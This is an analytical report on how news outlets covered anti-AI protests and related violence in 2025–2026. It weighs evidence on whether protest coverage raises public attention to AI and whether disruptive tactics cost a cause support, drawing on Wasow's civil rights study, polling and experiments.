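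San Francisco's local outlets took different approaches. KQED led with arrests and KTVU with safety. KALW, a public radio station, took the most local angle in its coverage of a smaller Stop AI protest two days earlier. It quoted the protesters' song, then asked Enrico Moretti, a Berkeley economist, how the share sale would affect housing in the area. He expected little effect and thought jobs or charitable donations might rise in the short term. KALW also asked Anthropic for comment, but the company didn't immediately provide one.

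The American outlets with a national audience, Mother Jones, Common Dreams and Futurism, wrote mainly about money and power on 19 November. All three were covering New York, where the protest was about pensions, and the first two are left-wing publications whose readers already care about the power of the rich. Their coverage is therefore weak evidence of a national preference for economic stories.

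In this selection, the content of stories varied more by the city they covered than by whether the outlet was local or national. In Futurism's earlier coverage, the headline on the San Francisco march in March was about AI that keeps improving itself, while the November story on New York was about arrests and pensions and didn't mention self-improvement. Since both came from the same outlet, the difference probably came from the protests. Judging by UA.News' summary, the Guardian covered both cities in one story, reporting self-improvement in the San Francisco part and regulation and surveillance in the New York part.

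### One report, several articles

Many of these articles relied on other outlets' reporting. IBTimes UK took its arrest figure from KQED. Financial Express based its account of the July march on Mission Local, the San Francisco Chronicle and a Reuters video, and Thubron drew on Business Insider's interview with Reichstadter. KTVU attributed its information about the February 2025 arrests to the Chronicle.

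Press releases spread in the same way. Wilkins and Common Dreams both printed a statement from the campaign Stop Funding Billionaires, which said that insiders could cash out while workers' retirement money remained exposed. Both also quoted the same statement by an arrested protester, and Common Dreams attributed its report of several arrests to the organisers. The risk here was that the organisers' claims would reach readers unchecked, whereas the protest paradigm predicts that coverage will rely too much on police and officials.

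Each retelling also leaves something out. Omni's *Jag tror att folk börjar förstå att något är fel*, a Swedish summary of the Guardian's report on 19 November, listed the protesters' concerns as the environment, national security, surveillance cameras and immigration enforcement. It quoted a demonstrator who blamed "capitalist imperialism" for the climate crisis and the cost of living. UA.News, summarising the same report, included the call for a global ban on recursive self-improvement, which Omni left out. Omni's readers could have taken the day for a protest against capitalism.

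The number of articles about a protest therefore overstates how many journalists attended. A group that wants its demand reported accurately has the most to gain from the few reporters who do attend, because the others will copy what they write.

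## What happened to the coverage after threats and violence?

Reporters began covering AI protest as crime news after an alleged threat to OpenAI's staff in November 2025 and a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Their main sources became police, prosecutors and lawyers. They also questioned PauseAI about a suspect who, according to the group, had only posted in its public chat forum. Several outlets printed that account, though some headlines linked the suspect to a wider movement. In September 2026, coverage turned to Anthropic after a magazine accused it of building a system to watch activists.

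### The lockdown at OpenAI

Stop AI was already in the national news in November 2025, before the alleged threat. Fortune (2026) recalled that a member of the group's legal defence team had served Altman with a subpoena, an order to give evidence, while he was onstage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The group then broke up in a dispute in which Sam Kirchner, one of its two founders, reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence and allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of its leaders.

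Just before 4 a.m. on 21 November, Kirchner wrote on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that morning San Francisco police received an emergency call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. The company told employees there to stay inside. According to a message on its internal chat system, a man from Stop AI had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees".

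The technology magazine Wired reported the lockdown the same day. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Wired wrote that the activist might also have tried to acquire weapons, but did not name him. Stop AI named him on X the next day.

Readers had little way to judge how serious the threat was. The main public evidence was a company's message to its staff, and reporters couldn't get Kirchner's side because he had disappeared. In mid-April 2026, Fortune reported that he was still missing. By then Stop AI was saying that it had removed Kirchner and his co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, in 2025, and that its current leaders were "deeply committed to nonviolence". The group still breaks the law by sitting in doorways.

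### The firebomb and the court case

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco at about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026 and set an outside gate on fire. WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026), an Associated Press report, says he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there and say he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document hostile to AI companies. Nobody was hurt, and officials did not say whether Altman was home.

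San Francisco's district attorney charged him with attempted arson and with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Those charges carry penalties of 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added charges of damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm, so the second charge is easy to misread. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* instead used the term "destructive device", which better describes what he allegedly had.

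Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial, but in July the defence was not asking for it. No court had yet tested the evidence against him, so what follows about his conduct is allegation.

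Headlines about the case varied more than the facts reported beneath them. On 14 April a judge ordered Moreno-Gama held without bail, and Ward told reporters that he had been in a mental health crisis and that this was "a property crime, at best". CNN's headline, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail* (Gold, 2026), was about the judge's decision, while WOKV's was about the mental health crisis. Fox News' headline, *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder* (2026), was also about the crisis, but "cries meltdown" makes it sound like an excuse. All three articles reported both the charges and Ward's objection to them.

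Craig Missakian, the US attorney, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Fox News printed that condition, but WOKV began the quotation at "We will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". Without the condition, readers could wrongly conclude that prosecutors had already decided the firebomb was a political act. Lawful protesters have reason to care about the difference, because they also want to change public policy.

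### From "PauseAI activist" to 34 messages

The first reports did not name the suspect or give a motive. The Next Web's *Police arrest 20-year-old after Molotov cocktail thrown* (2026) said so, but it stated as fact that the arrested man had thrown the bottle. Once his name was public, people began searching for his writings, and some online commentators called him a "PauseAI activist".

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and disputed that description. The group said that the accused man had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), PauseAI added that he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous".

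PauseAI had an obvious reason to play down the connection, but independent reporting is broadly consistent with its account. According to The Decoder (2026), he posted there in early December that midnight was near and that it was "time to actually act". A moderator told him that the group would ban anyone who called for violence. His post was probably the ambiguous message. The exchange shows that a moderator enforced the group's rules and that someone at PauseAI had noticed a worrying remark four months before the attack, though the remark could equally have been a call to join a march.

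Other outlets that retold the story differed in how close they made the connection seem. SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) and eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* both mentioned it, in different terms.

| Source | The suspect's connection with PauseAI |
|---|---|
| Online commentators, quoted by PauseAI | "PauseAI activist" |
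| OPB | No role in the group; joined its forum about two years ago; about 34 messages |
| SFist | Not a member; posted on the forum a number of times "two years ago" |
| The Decoder | Posted in early December; a moderator warned him |
| eWeek | No formal role; active on a server linked to the PauseAI community |
| Fox News | No formal ties |

SFist's wording implies that all his posts were two years old, which makes the connection sound older than it was. "No formal ties" is accurate but leaves open whether there were informal ones. The number of messages is more useful because readers can judge its significance for themselves.

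Headlines could connect the suspect to a movement without mentioning PauseAI. On 13 April, Fortune (2026) published a story whose passage on PauseAI was nearly identical to OPB's. OPB's headline described him as a man accused of an attack, while Fortune's called him a "20-year-old AI doomer". "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. Even on the strictest poll questions, about a quarter of American voters say that is likely, so the word groups the suspect with tens of millions of people.

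Two days later Fortune described PauseAI and Stop AI as anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack. The article reported Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence, but its headline grouped PauseAI, which forbids lawbreaking, with Stop AI, which practises it. SFist mentioned that Stop the AI Race, "a similar group", had recently demonstrated outside OpenAI and Anthropic. It called the demonstration peaceful and reported no connection between that group and the suspect, so the mention gave readers no information about the crime.

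### Gunfire near the house

Early on Sunday 12 April, two days after the firebomb, someone fired a shot from a moving vehicle near Altman's home. Police recovered several guns and arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, which means firing a gun carelessly and doesn't require an intention to hurt anyone or a grievance about AI. No one reported an injury. The Advocate called the shot "a separate incident".

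Fortune (2026) presented the gunfire as a second attack, in a story about a backlash against AI. The article said Altman had published a family photograph in the hope of deterring another attacker, continued with "To no avail", and then reported the arrest of "two more Gen Zers". The word "more" grouped them with the firebombing suspect, although little was known to link them except their generation. The writer did add in brackets that part of the story was still unclear, but only after connecting the two incidents.

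Whether the shot was an attack on Altman matters for judging the protest movement, because two attacks on him in three days would suggest a campaign, or at least an imitator, while one attack and one careless shot would not. The arrests on suspicion of negligence don't rule out a connection to Altman, since police may start with the charge that is easiest to support. But a reporter whose only evidence was those arrests had no good reason to call the shot an attack on him.

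### Did rhetoric cause the violence?

Within hours, Altman published a blog post along with the photograph of his husband and toddler. He wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" and mentioned an "incendiary article" from the week before, which a friend had warned him might put him in more danger. SFist took the article to be an unflattering New Yorker piece about him. Altman also wrote that anxiety about AI was justified and that much criticism of the industry was sincere, and he called for calmer "rhetoric and tactics". According to Gold, an OpenAI spokesperson later said that the company welcomed "a good faith debate" but that violence had no place in a democracy.

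Altman's argument is strongest when applied to personal attacks. Coverage that makes one man the face of an industry gives people looking for someone to blame a name and perhaps an address. Critics can oppose a company's decisions without singling out one person. But there is little sign that the article played a part in this case. The passages reporters quoted from the suspect's document are about human extinction, and he had been posting about AI for months before the article appeared.

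Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who accuses the media of spreading panic about AI, instead blames predictions of extinction for the threats. Techdirt made this case after the lockdown, urging people to confront the "social dynamics" that turn abstract fears into threats against those who build the technology. Someone who sincerely believes that a few companies will soon kill everyone he loves, and that no government will stop them, may see violence as self-defence. Most people who believe this will still reject violence, but when a message reaches millions, even one person who doesn't could carry out an attack.

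The published evidence on motive gives this argument some support. According to The Advocate, the document police found referred to "our impending extinction" and advocated killing, and its writer said he must "lead by example". It also listed AI executives and investors with their addresses. On Discord he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war in the *Dune* novels in which people destroy thinking machines. eWeek reports that his tone hardened and that he called AI development "a race to the grave".

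Ward, for the defence, says that her client is autistic and was in an acute crisis. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had only recently begun to have mental health problems. An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Illness could explain why he allegedly turned to violence when others with the same fear did not, and the fear could explain why he chose Altman. Someone acting on a delusion can also plan an attack. A trial may settle some of this, but the complaint that reporters quoted contains only what the prosecution selected from his writings.

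There are two good objections to blaming predictions of extinction for violence. First, the predictions may be right. If AI does threaten everyone, silence would leave the danger in place, and the heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 extinction statement would have to keep quiet too. Second, the fear is very common and violence over it is very rare, so fear alone can't be the cause. Weiss-Blatt could reply that she needs only the weaker claim that such predictions make violence somewhat more likely. That claim is plausible, but one case can't show how large the effect is.

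It also matters what else campaigners say when they predict catastrophe. PauseAI said that it wanted everyone to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI, according to Fortune. Campaigners give frightened listeners more choices when they also list lawful ways to respond.

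The main argument for lawful protest as a safety valve is that scientists and company heads will keep frightening people whether or not anyone marches. A protest group gives frightened people something peaceful to do, and companions who may object, as PauseAI's moderator did, when one of them starts to talk about violence.

The two cases do little to settle the question. Kirchner had a group, a cause and plenty to do, and he allegedly still lost faith in nonviolence. But his group broke the law, and supporters of lawful protest might say that repeated arrests without results wear people down. PauseAI says Moreno-Gama only posted messages, so his case can't show whether marching would have helped him. To find out, researchers would have to follow people with equally strong fears and compare those who joined lawful groups with those who did not.

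### Security at the companies

After the firebombing, news outlets began covering executives' safety as a separate subject. Fox News linked to a story about fears of copycat attacks on technology executives. In July Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that it tracked "concerning behavior" through a "person-of-interest process" to notice early when someone was becoming more dangerous. According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff had already been following several people involved in incidents that reached the police.

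On 9 September 2026, the investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw drew on these statements and his own findings in an article for The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. He wrote that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system to keep tabs on activists" who oppose the rapid development of AI. He also accused it of a "pre-crime" approach, meaning it tried to predict incidents and sometimes reported people to the police before any crime had happened. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment before publication.

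Much of his evidence came from Anthropic. In August the company had advertised for an intelligence specialist, at a salary of $180,000 to $230,000, to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats". The advertisement listed terrorism, crime and activism among these threats. In a podcast recorded in 2025, one of Anthropic's security managers described an alert his team received from Samdesk, which sells risk alerts. Protesters had moved a demonstration earlier in a city an executive was visiting. With about an hour's notice, the team sent the executive by another route to a hotel's service entrance. The podcast also mentioned a goal of "predictive and preventative" work on threats.

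The podcast predates the firebombing, so Anthropic did not begin watching protests because of it.

Boguslaw also retold a San Francisco Standard report about a man who told Claude that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* reports that he sent the message on 14 August and that Anthropic called the San Francisco police five days later. An Anthropic employee refused to show officers the full messages, citing company policy. The police did not arrest the man, who told the Standard that he had been joking.

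Few people would want a company to ignore such a message four months after someone firebombed a rival executive's home. Withholding the text is harder to defend because the police had to judge a threat they couldn't read, though it may have protected the user's privacy. Waiting five days also suggests that Anthropic didn't think the danger was immediate.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Boguslaw's. Anthropic watches for protests near its executives and buildings, counts activism as a possible threat and tracks individuals it is worried about. But the podcast example is about avoiding a crowd, not identifying the people in it, and the interview mentions prediction as an aim. Boguslaw calls the man with the rifle a frustrated Claude user, not an activist. His article does not show that Anthropic reported anyone to the police for taking part in a lawful protest.

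Anthropic later rejected the article's headline and approach. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera*, an Italian report, says the company denied building a predictive system to monitor activists or ever saying that it was. Anthropic described the work as the ordinary physical security that any large company provides for its staff. It did not dispute the job advertisement's wording, and said activism was only one of many categories of risk its team watched.

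That answer is partly reasonable, since a security team needs to know when a crowd will be outside. But the advertisement put protest, a lawful activity, in the same list as terrorism, when it could have asked for someone to assess threats connected with protests. Anthropic also did not say what information it keeps about protesters who threaten nobody, or for how long.

Other outlets repeated the accusation with varying caution. The next day, Krištopaitytė (2026) stated it as fact in the headline *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. Common Dreams attributed it to the investigation in *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, though "shows" implies that it was proven. Clubic posed it as a question in its headline. TecnoAndroid's headline claimed that Anthropic had reported anti-AI activists to the police,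 which goes beyond the cases Boguslaw described. Some September headlines made Anthropic look more dangerous than the evidence supported, as some April headlines had done to critics of AI companies.

Common Dreams quoted a law professor who said that as AI companies become more hated, they come under more pressure to report people to the police, including some who "shouldn't be targeted". A company faces few consequences for reporting a harmless person, but may face serious ones for staying silent about a real attacker. Over-reporting mostly harms the people reported, such as someone who made a bad joke.

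A pay dispute, as well as protesters' plans, affected security that month. Guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike, and Anthropic told its employees it would be best to work from home.

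## Does protest coverage make the public pay attention to a cause?

Protest coverage can make the public see an issue as more important. The best evidence comes from the American civil rights movement, which was far larger than the protests at AI companies and met with far more violence. Nobody has shown a similar effect for AI. Public attention to AI jumped in September 2026 after a researcher resigned, but that month's march in San Francisco came nine days later.

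### How a protest could set the agenda

News coverage of a protest can change the political agenda without changing anyone's view of AI. Suppose a march on OpenAI makes the evening news, and some viewers who already thought AI was developing too fast begin to see it as one of the country's main problems. They raise it with their representative in Congress, who decides the issue could win votes and asks for a hearing.

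Most Americans already want AI development to slow down, but only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues in The Argument's poll. Campaigners therefore have more to gain from making the issue more important to voters than from persuading more people to support a slowdown.

A protest may not draw lasting attention to its cause. Television covered only about one in nine of the Brussels demonstrations that Wouters studied, and a story about a blocked door may leave viewers thinking about policing rather than the cause. Attention can also fade before a legislature acts.

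### Wasow's study of the civil rights movement

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. "Agenda seeding" is his term for activists' efforts to get an issue into the news by staging events that reporters will cover, and to influence that coverage. Civil rights leaders often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. They chose Selma, Alabama, partly because it was close to television stations in Montgomery.

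Wasow compared records of protests with 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, about 400,000 pages of the Congressional Record and polls on the country's "most important problem". The share of Americans who named civil rights rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by mid-1963, as the movement built up to the March on Washington, then fell almost as quickly. Concern about crime and disorder, which Wasow calls "social control", stayed in single digits until the mid-to-late 1960s and reached about 41% in August 1967, after a summer of riots.

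Wasow used Granger causality tests to find out whether protests came before the attention or after it. He tested whether yesterday's protests and headlines together predict today's headlines better than yesterday's headlines alone. He also tested the reverse, whether headlines help predict protests, and ran both tests for nonviolent and violent protests.

| What Wasow measured | Nonviolent protests | Violent protests |
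|---|---|---|
| Front-page headlines | Predicted more on civil rights | Predicted more on riots |
| Speeches in Congress | Predicted more on civil rights | Predicted more on riots |
| "Most important problem" in polls | Predicted more answers of civil rights | No significant prediction for social control |
| Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties | Rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points | Fell by 2.2 to 5.4 points |

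Wasow may have found no link between violent protests and public opinion because of his data. Pollsters asked the question at irregular intervals, so he had to estimate the months in between, and a monthly series can miss a reaction that happens within days. As a check, he tested whether nonviolent protests predicted talk of riots and whether violent ones predicted talk of civil rights. They did not in 17 of 18 tests.

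Granger causality tests show only that one thing helps to predict another, not that it causes it. An upcoming vote in Congress could draw both marchers and reporters, and headlines about civil rights did increase when Congress was considering civil rights bills. Wasow also found influence in the other direction, from politicians and newspapers to the rest. His results are good evidence that protesters helped set the agenda, along with politicians and newspapers.

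The type of protest also affected what people read. In 3,213 articles about 500 protests, "march" was about two and a half times as common in coverage of nonviolent protests, and "shot" was about three times as common in coverage of violent ones. In articles on nonviolent protests, "store" often referred to the target of a boycott or sit-in, while in articles on violent ones it often appeared with "loot".

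Police violence increased coverage without changing this pattern. Articles still used the language of rights when police attacked peaceful protesters, and the language of riots when protesters were violent and police held back. Violence by protesters therefore brought more attention, but much of it went to disorder instead of their demands.

### Did the protests change votes?

Wasow also wanted to know whether protests changed how people voted. He used a model that, slightly simplified, is

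Democratic share now = *b* × protest nearby + *c* × Democratic share last time + other factors + a constant for the county.

"Protest nearby" is 1 if a protest took place within 100 miles of the county in the two years before the election, and 0 otherwise. *b* is the effect Wasow wanted to estimate. The constant accounts for anything about a county that stays the same over time, so the model in effect compares each county with itself in other elections. Wasow ran some versions only on counties that were at least 90% white, because the results in those counties are a good guide to how white people voted.

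But protests do not happen at random. A county where tension was rising for some other reason might have had both a riot and a swing to the Republicans. Wasow used the weather to try to address this problem.

After Martin Luther King's murder on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out across the United States. People gather outside less when it rains, so rain made riots less likely in some places for reasons unrelated to politics. Comparing the November vote in places where it had rained and places where it hadn't is therefore close to an experiment. Rainfall here is an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the outcome (the vote) only by changing the suspected cause (the riots).

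With this method, Wasow estimated that violent protests reduced the Democratic share in nearby, mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain earlier or later that month, when there were few or no riots, was not significantly related to the vote. He then simulated the election 10,000 times without the April riots, using a much smaller effect of about 2 points. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

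### Objections to the study

The rainfall method works only if April's rain affected November's votes solely through the riots. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and found 194 possible violations of this condition in research that uses weather this way. If rain affects as many things as social scientists claim, it is hard to believe that it affected votes only through riots.

Wasow's checks on other weeks answer part of this objection. If rainy places simply voted differently, rain in late April should have predicted the vote too. But the checks can't rule out a problem particular to the week after the murder. For example, rain might also have kept people away from peaceful vigils, and the estimate would then mix the effects of vigils and riots.

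Gaurav Sood, quoted in the blog post *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), points out that researchers can measure rain in different ways, such as by how much fell or how long it lasted, and can choose whichever measure gives the strongest result. He considers short, local changes in weather, the kind Wasow used, less suspect than long-term ones. Neighbouring counties also tend to get the same rain, so hundreds of counties under one storm provide much less evidence than hundreds of separate experiments would.

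Wasow's ordinary comparisons for April 1968, which don't use rainfall, put the fall at only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The rainfall estimate is three to five times as large, which could mean that the method corrected a bias or introduced one. The smaller figure is safer to rely on and is close to the one Wasow used in his simulation.

In *How Should Values Influence Social Science Research?*, Nathan Robinson (2020) accepts Wasow's numbers but objects to judging protests by whether they helped elect Humphrey. Humphrey supported the Vietnam War, and many rioters may not have cared whether he won. Robinson also argues that it is misleading to treat the riots as a chosen tactic, because they were an outburst of anger at King's murder. He notes that Congress passed the Fair Housing Act a week after the murder.

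That law also shows that it can be hard to tell whether attention helped a cause. Wasow notes that the Civil Rights Act of 1968, which contained the law, also included an anti-riot measure backed by conservatives, so politicians responded to the events of April with both a concession and a crackdown.

Robinson's objection is less of a problem for the findings on attention, which don't depend on who deserved to win in 1968 or on rainfall. The evidence that protests influenced headlines and speeches in Congress is therefore stronger than the evidence that they decided an election.

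### How far the findings apply to AI

The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying Wasow's findings directly to the present, since racial politics have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. Applying them to AI is an even bigger step, because Wasow's theory is about a minority facing a hostile majority, while AI protesters mostly have the majority's support but lack its attention.

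Protests against AI companies also lack much of what made the civil rights movement news. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma, Alabama, partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers in front of the cameras. Wasow quotes a reporter who found a peaceful picket line in Mississippi dull because "blood and guts are news". When Stop AI members blocked Anthropic's doors in November 2026, police took four people to a station and gave them citations.

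The number of protests also matters. Public concern about civil rights dropped within months of its peak, even though the protests Wasow studied spanned more than a decade and included over 750 that turned violent. A few AI marches a year, each with a few hundred people, are unlikely to keep AI risk in the public mind by themselves.

Protests can also work without reaching the wider public. The blog post *When do protests affect policy?* (2017) concludes that they do this by mobilising activists and potential activists, who then persuade others. For example, someone might join PauseAI at a march and spend the next year writing to politicians, and neither headlines nor polls would show that person's influence.

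### What drew attention to AI in 2026

The best way to test agenda-setting on AI would be to count news stories and internet searches daily and see how they changed around each march. Nobody seems to have published a series that covers both the marches and the year's other big AI events. A monthly series would be of little use because the break-in at Hugging Face happened within days of the 11 July march, so their effects would be hard to separate.

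There is some evidence on what caused the September surge. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon went public with his reasons for leaving Anthropic, accusing the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that his posts had more than 100 million views on X and drew responses from people as different as Senator Bernie Sanders and the singer Sheryl Crow. Views count each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who saw the posts was smaller.

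Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de inteligencia artificial?* reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% in September compared with August, and links the rise to Coxon's warning. That would mean at least 51 times as many searches, though the starting number may have been very low. Searches for "what you need to survive" rose about elevenfold. The analysis comes from Nibble, a learning app that stands to benefit if people want to learn new skills.

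Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* describes how the news reached people who don't normally follow AI. Two parents questioned Representative Josh Gottheimer about it at his daughter's field hockey game. A worship leader at a church in Miami told the pastor that it felt "next level because it's everywhere in the press now". These anecdotes look like agenda-setting, although Gottheimer had already introduced bills on AI oversight, so the parents' questions did not prompt him to act.

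Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development, came out on 12 September, four days after Coxon's warning. It can't have started the surge, because *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) had already described rapidly spreading fears by 10 September. The essay probably helped keep the subject in the news. On 14 September, *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (PBS News, 2026) credited warnings from inside the industry with reviving the debate over loss of control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, most Americans said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

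The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* seems to have had much less effect on the public. More than 1,000 staff from the major AI companies signed it in late July, asking for a way to slow development. After Coxon's resignation, Nate Soares, who has warned of extinction for years, told a reporter that the message "never broke containment until now". If so, neither the letter nor the marches of February, March and July had reached a mass audience. Daniel Roher, who released a documentary on AI risk in March, had expected it to have more impact. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he started getting more calls from friends and family who wanted his view of the risks.

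Coxon's warning may have had such an effect because people had already heard about the Hugging Face break-in. Rakesh Shah, an executive at a cybersecurity company, said that the break-in and the warning together had changed how his customers talked about being hacked. Protesters may similarly have made people more receptive before September, or influenced employees who walked past them each morning, but no published evidence shows that they did.

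The march of 17 September can't have caused the surge that began on 8 September. More likely, the surge helped the march get coverage.

### A rough before-and-after test

Asking the same question before and after a series of events can at least show whether opinion changed. Quinnipiac has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in their daily lives. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 contains the first two results, and the September poll contains the third.

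| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The share expecting more harm fell by two points between March and September 2026, a period that included the firebomb at Sam Altman's home, the Hugging Face break-in, two marches in San Francisco and Coxon's resignation. The margin of error for the difference between the two polls is about 4.8 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of almost 7 points and a rise of almost 3. A large rise in this particular worry is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

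The test has other limits. Quinnipiac conducted its March interviews from 19 to 23 March, and nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco on 21 March, so the poll doesn't provide a baseline from before the protests. The question also can't detect whether people who already expected more harm than good became much more worried. Because the question is about daily life, someone who fears extinction could still answer favorably if they find AI useful at work.

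Most importantly, the question doesn't measure salience. Millions of people could have come to see AI as a far more pressing issue without changing their view of whether it does harm. Repeating The Argument's question about voters' top two issues would be a better test.

Results from other repeated questions are mixed. YouGov concluded from a poll of 18–21 September that concerns about AI were "rising quickly". UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57% thought President Trump had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March, though people may have become more critical of him in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. That gives politicians a reason to respond, but it doesn't show how many people would change their vote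 over the issue.

The big change in Quinnipiac's series came earlier, when the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The hunger strikes and the London march of February 2026 took place in that period, but they may not explain the change, because concern also grew about jobs and education, which were not what the hunger strikers were protesting about. Over the same months, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share expecting it to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%.

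Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of respondents in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 said AI does more harm than good. They could also answer that it does equal harm and good. Worry was about as common in 2023, when PauseAI had only just begun, as it was after the hunger strikes and the first large marches.

Even a sharp rise in public concern between March and September would not have shown that protests caused it. The incidents, resignations and warnings all pushed opinion in the same direction, often within days of each other, and a national poll has no comparison group of people who heard about the incidents but not the marches. Researchers can't compare places near protests with places far from them, as Wasow did with counties, because the campaign to pause AI has held only a handful of marches, nearly all in San Francisco and London.

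July's weekend of protests over data centres, held in 42 states, was large enough for researchers to compare places that had a protest with similar places that did not. A survey that asked people in both kinds of place to name their most important issues, before and after such a weekend, would come much closer to showing whether protests over AI put it on the public's agenda.

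## Does disruptive protest cost a cause its support?

Disruptive protest usually makes people dislike the protesters, but it turns them against the cause much less often. Some experiments have found that it reduces support for the cause, while surveys taken around the time of real climate protests mostly haven't. More moderate groups in the same movement sometimes gain a little support. Most of this evidence is about climate change, and AI differs from it in ways that could make disruption either more or less damaging to support.

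A commuter who sees a news report about Stop AI members blocking a company's doors may decide that they are a nuisance but still want AI development to slow down. She may even think better of PauseAI, which stays within the law. A pollster who asks only about the protesters won't find out what she thinks of slowing AI development or of PauseAI.

### Why extreme tactics put people off

The best-known case that disruptive protest harms a cause comes from Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma* (2020), which, according to Psyciencia, included six experiments with 3,399 participants in total. The researchers tested reactions to several movements, including animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump campaigns. They counted protest actions as extreme if people saw them as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

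In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its central cause less. The researchers traced this to moral judgement. People who thought an action was immoral felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and so supported it less.

Disruptive protesters lost support even among people who shared their politics. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who stopped his supporters from driving to a campaign event. Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but this evidence suggests they would still become less supportive of protesters who used similar tactics to demand it.

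Activists tend to expect extreme action to win support. The same researchers found this in a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven of whom were at least somewhat willing to take such action. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, thinks activists overestimate how strongly other people feel about the issue. The dilemma in the title is that extreme tactics attract attention and put pressure on institutions but can also reduce public support. The article suggests that a new movement might start with extreme tactics to get noticed and then moderate them.

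In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) measured support for an invented animal rights group. Some of the roughly 1,100 participants read that the group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that its activists blocked traffic and office entrances, doused meat trucks with blood and in some cases advocated violence. The average support score was 3.94 for the peaceful version and 2.99 for the other, a gap of about half a standard deviation. If support follows a bell curve, a loss of that size would take a group from 50% support to about 31%.

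The group's demand affected support more than its tactics did. Average support was 4.46 when the group wanted better conditions on factory farms and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop using animal products altogether. If people respond similarly to AI protests, Stop AI may lose more support by demanding a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence than by sitting in doorways.

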